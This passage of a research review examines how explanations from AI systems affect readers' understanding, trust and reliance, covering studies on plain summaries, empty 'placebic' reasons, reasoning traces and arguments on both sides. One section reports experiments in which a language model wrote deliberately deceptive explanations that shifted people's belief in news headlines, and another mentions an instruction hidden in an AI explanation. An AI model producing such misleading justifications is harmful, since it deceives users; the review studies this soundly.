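Readers can also find a text simple but learn less from it. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written plain summaries of 50 medical abstracts with six summaries of each abstract written by a language model. The 150 readers, who had no medical training, rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human ones for simplicity, coherence and accuracy, but answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly after reading them. They gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries that the model had been told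 to make simple.

These readers were paid online workers, and only 34% of their complete responses passed the researchers' checks on attention and completion time. The main comparison used all the complete responses, so it may include many careless answers. Random carelessness would normally hide a difference rather than create one, but I would still want the result repeated with more attentive readers.

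Readers did better on the questions when they felt a summary gave them the background they needed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why removing hard words may not be enough. If the bank changes "file thickness" to "length of credit record", the applicant still needs to know why a short record counts against a borrower.

Readability formulas, which mostly count syllables, letters and words per sentence, would not have revealed the problem. In Guo and colleagues' study, they rated the AI summaries as easier than the human ones, and their scores for the human summaries and the original abstracts did not differ significantly. But in *Not too long do read* (2025), such formulas rated very short AI summaries of papers as harder than both the human summaries and the abstracts. An operator that checks its explanations only with a formula could therefore judge them easier or harder to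 read than they are.

AI judges can miss the problem too. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models gave high marks to AI explanations that were well structured but wordy. People who read these explanations learned no more than people who worked out the task themselves. Brief explanations by experts, which kept to the central rule, did help learners who had started out well, though this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

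### Tailoring explanations to the reader

If experts want precision and novices want background, one text can't suit both. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), experts valued technical detail, while novices responded better to stories and examples. A chatbot could in principle give each reader a different version.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, compared personalised medical summaries with expert-written ones in a study of 50 people who had no medical background. Each person read expert summaries on three topics. On three other topics, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on their questions. Participants scored 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions after the personalised summaries and 9.03 after the expert ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13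 did worse.

The improvement may not come from the personalised text, because the conversation itself could have taught people something. Participants also always read the personalised summaries last, after practising on the others. They rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, but a person's ratings were almost unrelated to their comprehension score. In Guo and colleagues' study, by contrast, higher ratings went with slightly better comprehension.

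Tailoring also introduced errors. When Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 tailor summaries to a reader's profile, the share of its added explanatory claims that could be supported by medical papers fell from 64% to 51%. Novices need the added background, but it is also where the model goes beyond its source, and they are the readers least able to notice when it does.

It may be hard to tailor answers to users with intermediate expertise. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave users of a business software product timed exams with help from an AI assistant. One version of the assistant gave novices step-by-step answers with little jargon, experts short technical answers, and intermediate users a mixture. On questions where people used the assistant, novices scored 56% with tailored answers and 49% without, and experts scored 74% and 68%,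 but intermediate users scored lower with tailoring (51%) than without it (56%). Each group had only four or five people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

A more modest kind of tailoring changes only the order of the information. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), readers answered 86.5% of questions about a recommendation correctly when their own history determined the order of its explanation, compared with between 64% and 73% for three other ways of ordering it. Reordering doesn't change the vocabulary, so it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what "revolving utilisation" means.

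Language models also have trouble writing at a requested level. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked five models to answer 98 scientific questions at five levels of complexity, from college student to senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. This share should have risen at every step, but even for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it did so on only 46% of the questions. That is far better than chance for five levels, and newer models may do better. But the top levels were barely distinct, and Sonnet 4.5 used more jargon at the fifth level than at the fourth only 55% of the time.

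In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), adding information about the recommender system to the model's instructions changed the reading ease of its explanations more than stating the reader's expertise did. When the model had no information about a user's preferences, it sometimes invented them.

Users could choose how complex an explanation is themselves. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly academics, a slider that made a chatbot's answers simpler or more complex, and 13 of them liked having the choice. A slider also removes the need to guess how much a reader knows. But readers who find a simple version clear may not realise what it leaves out.

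### Easy explanations that readers over-read

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people recognize what they can't infer from an explanation. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts disease. For each, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open. The correct response to the open statement was "cannot infer from the explanation".

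One explanation was a chart of how important each factor was to the model overall. The chart didn't show whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower a patient's predicted risk, but many readers thought they could tell from it. Another was a what-if explanation. A loan applicant told that paying £500 off a credit card would have secured the loan might wrongly conclude that the card was the main reason for the refusal.

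Participants correctly judged what an explanation did show 68% of the time for the importance chart, 85% for a plot of how two factors affected the prediction, 53% for the what-if explanation and 50% for a display of the model's structure. On the open statements, the what-if explanation did best, but even with it only 39% of people recognised that they couldn't tell. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the more accessible an explanation is, the more people read into it.

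That conclusion rests on four kinds of explanation, and the pattern is inconsistent. The display of the model's structure was the hardest to understand, but in the main statistical analysis people over-read it about as much as the two easy explanations. Some participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up. There is stronger evidence that people over-read all four, including the ones they found difficult.

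On the statements that an explanation settled, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on the open statements, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. Xuan and colleagues suggest that explanations should state what they leave out. For example, a note on the importance chart could tell readers that it doesn't show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk.

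## Experiments on reasons that carry no information

Jargon can make a circular explanation seem informative. Other experiments leave out the jargon to test whether people respond to the form of a reason alone.

### The photocopier experiment

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known of these, the photocopier experiment. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some heard only the request: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

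| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues proposed that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour if the person asking gives a reason, and that they don't pay attention to the reason itself unless the favour would inconvenience them.

The finding rests on few people. Each small-favour group had 15 or 16 members, so 60% means nine people and 93% means fourteen. The difference between those two groups alone is not quite significant (p = 0.08 on Fisher's exact test). Langer and colleagues found a significant difference by comparing both groups that heard a reason with the group that heard none. With the large favour, the real reason's advantage was also not significant.

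Their second experiment gave mixed support. They mailed a pointless questionnaire to doctors and to people from the telephone directory. When the covering letter took a familiar form, doctors returned the questionnaire more often (55% against 32%), but people from the directory returned it less often (20% against 37%).

*Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) repeated the photocopier experiment with new reasons. People complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, selfish reasons like the first also got less compliance than the original wordings, and neither study reproduced the 1978 results. People were evidently listening to the reasons, since a selfish one would have worked as well as any other if any reason were enough.

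This doesn't prove that an empty reason is useless. "I don't want to wait" reveals something unflattering about the speaker, while "I have to make copies" reveals nothing. But a listener who assumes that the speaker is cooperating, as Grice described, might infer that the copies are urgent, which would mean interpreting the reason rather than ignoring it.

### Empty explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although she liked salad least and wanted to eat something else as long as this did not affect the result too much.

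Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. For instance, when the app asked for personal details, the empty explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", while the real one was that the app would use them to work out the mother's calorie and nutrient needs.

None of the ten people in the group without explanations chose the salad, and all cited the mother's dislike of it. In each of the other two groups, four of the ten people chose it. Those two groups also gave similar answers to questions about trust, mostly higher than the first group's.

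A study this small can only suggest an effect. Even if empty explanations made no difference, the four of the 20 participants who chose salad would all be in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. Every participant had a background in IT, and no one's health depended on the choice.

The wording of the "empty" text at lunch is also a problem, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The promise was relevant even though the reason carried no information, because the mother had agreed to eat salad if avoiding it meant giving up too much. The four people who chose salad after reading this text said they wanted the best possible result for her, so the promise may have persuaded them regardless of the reason.

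*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested what 108 people learned from practising chess puzzles. After a wrong move, the software recommended the best one. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A fork attacks two pieces at once, and forks came up again in the test.

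The group with empty explanations scored highest during practice, significantly better than the group with no explanations. In the test, which everyone took without help, its average score fell by 21%. The average fell by 7% in the group without explanations and rose by 2% in the group with informative ones. The only significant difference in the test was between the informative and empty groups. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

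Shymanski and colleagues suggest that empty explanations gave people confidence in the software, and then in themselves, without teaching them anything. That would mean the explanations backfired, but the evidence is weak. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished them, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes.

Their Social Security experiment was a cleaner test because hardly anyone knew the task beforehand. Some of its empty explanations were quite long. One was that, for couples, each spouse's benefit, age and lifespan "work together to determine the best times to file". Like the loan letter, it lists the inputs but not their effects.

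Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether the groups were equivalent, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Readers of empty and informative explanations rated the AI agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, though this result only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The informative group had significantly lower test error than the empty group, but not than the group without explanations (p = 0.073), whose members could still learn from the correct answers they saw in practice. The informative group also earned larger bonuses, but these are inconclusive because any answer at least four years out earned nothing, however large the error.

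Contrary to the researchers' prediction, empty explanations did not make people happier with the practice session than no explanation (p = 0.61). The researchers did not compare ratings of the agent between people who had explanations and people who had none. The experiment is therefore good evidence that satisfaction ratings can't be used to tell an empty explanation from an informative one, but not that people are more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none.

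### When uninformative explanations lower trust

Other experiments found that worthless explanations lowered people's trust in AI. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had 286 people judge whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then showed them the same tweets with a classifier's verdicts. For some participants, they highlighted the four words that had most influenced each verdict. Others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time.

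The table covers the two better classifiers. A switch means that a participant changed their first answer to match the classifier's, and the percentages show how often participants switched when they could have.

| | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate: reported trust | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 97% accurate: switched to a right verdict | 26% | 32% | 19% |
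| 97% accurate: switched to a wrong verdict | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| 76% accurate: reported trust | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 76% accurate: switched to a right verdict | 33% | 27% | 19% |
| 76% accurate: switched to a wrong verdict | 11% | 12% | 13% |

With the 76% classifier, random highlights significantly lowered reported trust. People who saw them adopted fewer of the classifier's correct verdicts than people who saw no highlights, and about as many of its wrong ones. But when the classifier agreed with a participant's wrong answer, people with random highlights corrected themselves 19% of the time, compared with 5% for people without highlights. The random highlights may have made them look again.

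People said they trusted the 97% classifier most when it had no highlights, yet without highlights they were also least likely to switch to its answer when it was wrong. Each participant had at most one chance to do so, and each group had only about 30 people, so the switching figures are noisy. No kind of highlighting made people trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people in an image-classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy participants had observed. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested inaccurate explanations in a system that recognises activities in videos. People who saw them performed worse, and agreed with the system less, than people who saw no explanation.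 Inaccurate explanations differ somewhat from empty ones because they can also mislead.

Explanations can also be fluent but baseless. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Forty participants also saw a "bogus" explanation of each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

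Seven of these 40 people switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations. But among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust. Neither difference was significant. Participants in both groups rarely changed their minds, which left little room for the explanations to have an effect. Nobody remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, though the AI had supposedly seen only the title, singer, country and lyrics.

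### What separates the two sets of results

These studies differ in many ways, so we can only infer which differences matter. The most important is probably whether readers can see that the explanation is worthless. "Because they are necessary for the algorithm" reads like an ordinary reason and gives readers nothing to object to. But if the software highlights "the" and "on" to explain why a tweet is offensive, readers can easily see that something is wrong. The Eurovision explanations had no better basis than the random highlights, but they read well, and reported trust didn't fall.

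It also matters whether people have another way to judge the system. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants had already classified the tweets themselves, so they could see how often the classifier agreed with them. Its accuracy affected their trust more than its explanations did. The people planning a diet had no such check because they never found out whether the diet worked, and most loan applicants don't have one either.

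The effect of stakes is harder to assess because only the photocopier experiment varied them, and its results have been difficult to replicate. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app and wanted someone to repeat the test with medical decisions. Participants in the Social Security experiment rated the two kinds of explanation alike even though they could earn money by learning the task, but they faced no penalty for careless ratings.

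Who people think wrote an explanation may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had given them. They report a similar result from Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. These results would fit the photocopier experiment, in which a person made the request. But Shymanski and colleagues also cite Pias and colleagues (2024), who found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. People may treat a chatbot that writes in the first person more like a human author than they would treat a classifier, but none of these experiments tested that.

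All of this assumes that people read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) studied 283 people who predicted which students would drop out of university, with advice from an AI. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with their first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds considering the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases. They spent about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

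People who skim explanations are unlikely to notice when one is empty, but they may not gain much from an informative one either. These participants still improved from 65.5% correct on their own to 72.3% after seeing the AI's advice, and quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones.

Little research has tested the effect of repeating such explanations. Participants in the chess and Social Security experiments saw explanations for at most ten practice problems, but people may see hundreds of repetitions of a chatbot's stock refusal or a social network's generic reason for showing a post.

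### The empty explanation as a control

Many experiments compare people who get an explanation with people who get none. The two groups differ both in what they know and in whether they saw any text. Drug trials deal with the equivalent problem by giving the control group a placebo. Eiband and colleagues proposed giving the control group an explanation that carries no information, so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence.

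Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked language models, as stand-ins for lay readers, to estimate how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching explanation and 3.90 with one written for a different week. The last two did not differ significantly. A study without the third condition might credit the higher confidence to the explanation's content. Accuracy was similar in all three conditions, at 45%, 48% and 46% respectively. Human readers might react differently, but the same design would work for them.

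Researchers still need a group that gets no explanations, however, as well as one that gets empty ones. In the Social Security experiment, the informative group's average error was 0.53 years smaller than the empty group's but only 0.35 years smaller than that of people without explanations. Using only the empty group as a control would have made the informative explanations look more useful than they were, and researchers couldn't have told whether the explanations had backfired.

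The placebo must also be convincing. Random highlights make a poor one because participants can see that they are nonsense. Shymanski and colleagues likewise consider random, misleading and false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. An empty explanation should match the real one in length, layout and timing. In the chess study, the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people who received either empty or informative explanations. The group without explanations saw no blur, so only the comparison between empty and informative explanations was free of this problem.

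## Experiments on persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Unlike an empty explanation, a chatbot's justification for a wrong answer usually gives the reader reasons to weigh, and many of them may be true. The chatbot that wrongly averaged 60 and 40 km/h, for example, was right that the two legs were equally long. Researchers study whether such justifications lead people to accept more wrong answers, and whether people also accept enough extra right answers to make up for it.

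Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to check difficult factual claims. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who had no help. Where ChatGPT was wrong, however, they judged only 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help.

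### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether length alone makes an answer more convincing. The 301 participants read questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were exam questions on academic subjects and others were trivia. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, so they had to judge mainly by the text of the answers.

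In one experiment, 179 of these people saw explanations of three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and a degree of certainty, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The middle version added a reason and had a median length of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The longest had a median length of 64 to 115. People were more confident in an answer when it came with a reason, and more confident still when the reason was long.

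The long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Participants averaged 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons at all, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers could not get from the explanations.

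One of the physics questions asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. In a short explanation that the researchers had told it to write confidently, the model wrote that this was because velocity "is conserved in collisions". In fact, it is momentum that is conserved, and the carts share a velocity because they are stuck together. A reader who knew little physics would have accepted the right answer for a wrong reason, while one who spotted the mistake might have rejected the answer.

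Participants were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence estimates became more accurate. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

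Length is therefore a poor guide to reliability, and chatbots give long answers by default, possibly because people prefer them in training.

### Sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations affect what people do as well as how confident they are. In the experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. An imaginary AI called Theta also answered every question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

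| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-acceptance rate | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row averages the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they had no explanation or sources, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

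Explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points and of right answers by 11. This is overreliance, but people still did slightly better overall. If these acceptance rates held for other systems, explanations would improve accuracy for any system that is right more than about 30% of the time. For such a system, they would do net harm only if accepting a wrong answer were much worse than rejecting a right one.

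Sources worked better because they led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Theta was right half the time, and at that accuracy sources without an explanation gave the best results. If a system were right more than about 57% of the time, giving both sources and an explanation would work better, assuming the same acceptance rates.

Unlike some links chatbots give, these were genuine and mostly led to accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. An explanation may also discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people checking facts used the underlying evidence less when they also had a written explanation, but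 went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations supporting wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

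Contradictions seem to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect but done little more, because people accepted wrong answers 73.2% of the time when they saw no explanation. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in some other way. But Si and colleagues had similarly found that when participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York, then gave those same places for his death and burial.

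Readers may also check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning contained an error. Those who agreed more also detected fewer errors.

### Deliberately deceptive explanations

Kim and colleagues got their wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was right. Someone who wanted to mislead people could do the same. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with news headlines.

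The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), for a total of 11,780 observations. After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw reasons for them. To produce each reason, the researchers chose either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and had GPT-3 complete the sentence.

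Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little over 40% in each case, so most of the combined effect came from the labels.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false information may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can raise their rating only a little but can lower it a lot. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the effect of adding reasons to a label.

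The effect of bad logic was more complicated. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), includes an explanation that would fail this test. The explanation supports a headline about Newsmax's plans to expand by pointing out that the news channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand.

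When a deceptive explanation called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the logic was invalid (an estimated effect of −0.35, p = 0.02). This suggests that some readers noticed that the reasons didn't support the conclusion. But invalid logic didn't help when the AI called a true headline false. People may have believed the headline even less, although this effect was not significant (−0.31, p = 0.13). Perhaps a muddled explanation makes people doubt a headline whether the AI calls it true or false, which would help them reject false headlines but also make them doubt true ones.

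People who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were just as affected by the deceptive explanations as people who scored poorly. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, though this may partly reflect overconfidence because they rated their own knowledge.

The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept those that ranked best on relevance and lack of repetition, so the results show what a selective deceiver could achieve with an old model, not how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead people. Deciding what counts as deceptive can also be hard. The earlier version, which tested trivia as well as headlines, lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and gives "the box is bright orange" as an example of a deceptive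 explanation, even though flight recorders are orange.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and justifications

Palod and colleagues compared the effects of different kinds of text from a reasoning model on people who couldn't easily solve the problems it was answering. The participants had finished high school, and the mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right.

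Participants saw the answer on its own, with the model's full reasoning trace, with a summary of the trace, with a post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer, or with arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
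| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The accuracy column is calculated from the two columns before it. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7% of the right answers and rejected 53.1% of the wrong ones. Half of the answers were right, so their accuracy was (67.7 + 53.1) / 2 = 60.4%. For the other groups, the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report differ from those in the table by up to 1.3 points.

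Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For people who saw only the answer, it is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%. That is the highest figure in the column, although they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same limitation.

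The measure also combines how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. If people accept more right answers and just as many wrong ones, false trust falls even though they are no better at catching errors. This happened with reasoning traces. People who saw them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw nothing (54.0% and 54.2%) but accepted 14.6 points more of the right ones, so on these numbers the traces did more good than harm.

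Each group had about 25 people, who together made roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers. A gap between two groups would need to be around 14 points to stand out clearly from chance. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by 7.3, so either difference could easily be due to chance. The increases in acceptance of right answers for traces and one-sided arguments are close to the threshold. The data give some evidence that explanations made people more willing to accept answers, and most of the additional answers they accepted were right. They don't establish that any of the explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

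A better sign of persuasion is that participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they didn't. They also judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). This doesn't prove that the trace persuaded them, because some may have called it helpful after already deciding to accept the answer. Helpfulness was also only a weak guide to whether an answer was right. About 55% of the answers whose traces people found helpful were right, compared with about 44% of the others.

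### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues recommend giving users arguments for and against an answer. People who saw both were the least likely in the study to accept wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. Si and colleagues had tried the same idea in 2023 with groups of 16. They replaced ChatGPT's explanation with one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and did not tell participants which side ChatGPT favoured.

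When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people's accuracy rose from 35% with the usual explanation to 56% with both arguments. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant. The net effect depends on how often the system is right, and the gain and the loss cancel out when it is right 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and at that rate adding the second argument would lower overall accuracy by about six points.

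Palod and colleagues' figures give a similar threshold. Compared with people who saw only the argument for an answer, people who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 11.1 percentage points less often and right answers 6.3 points less often. Seeing both sides would therefore lead to more correct decisions only if the system was right less than about 64% of the time, and the researchers had set its accuracy at 50%. The samples are small, so neither threshold is precise. But for a model that is usually right, showing arguments on both sides makes sense mainly where accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

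Readers also need some way to tell which argument is better. Si and colleagues' participants most often chose the side that seemed stronger. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both arguments led to the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the wrong side. For example, one claim was that the only verified original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars. Participants saw that even the argument for the claim referred to more than one sled.

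A more capable model's arguments might not reveal in this way that the answer is wrong. ChatGPT already argued convincingly for the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, just by asserting it. The opposing argument was that he ranks fifth, which is correct. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which assertion is true.

### The "Persuasion Paradox" and its revision

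Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, at first reached a much stronger conclusion, that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI" without reliably making people more accurate. On 18 August they posted a revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the revision dropped the paradox claim, and its new abstract concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

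The original conclusion came from visual puzzles. Each showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either written text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the model's answer. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

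*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 28 participants who tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how people dealt with wrong answers, since higher confidence does not necessarily mean accepting more errors. They divided 100 students into groups of 20 and gave them ten puzzles, six of which the AI had answered correctly. When the AI was wrong, people who read written explanations rejected its answer and chose the right one 16.2% of the time, while people who saw the model's probability for each option did so 37.5% of the time.

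In the revised analysis, the variation in recovery between the groups with AI help narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), although the difference looks large. Cohen and colleagues had originally reported a highly significant result, with the same test statistic as for overall accuracy, which suggests a mix-up. With 20 people per group, the revised result doesn't show that explanations are harmless either. In the first experiment, though, explanations had no effect on puzzles that the AI got wrong. Participants were right on 33.7% of those both before and after they saw the explanation.

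The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Each question gives a short argument and asks what follows from it or what is wrong with it. Eighty students in four groups each answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
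| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanations gave the best results on every measure, better even than explanations by LSAT experts. The people who read them were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. They also recovered from more errors, whereas they would have recovered from fewer if fluent text simply made people agree.

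Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to the form of the task. Logic questions and their explanations are both in words, whereas readers of a visual puzzle's explanation have to turn the words back into shapes. The explanations may also have differed in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that explained the puzzles in the first experiment, couldn't always count the shapes correctly, and the researchers had to tell it how many there were. The probabilities also worked better on the puzzles, perhaps because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the logic questions.

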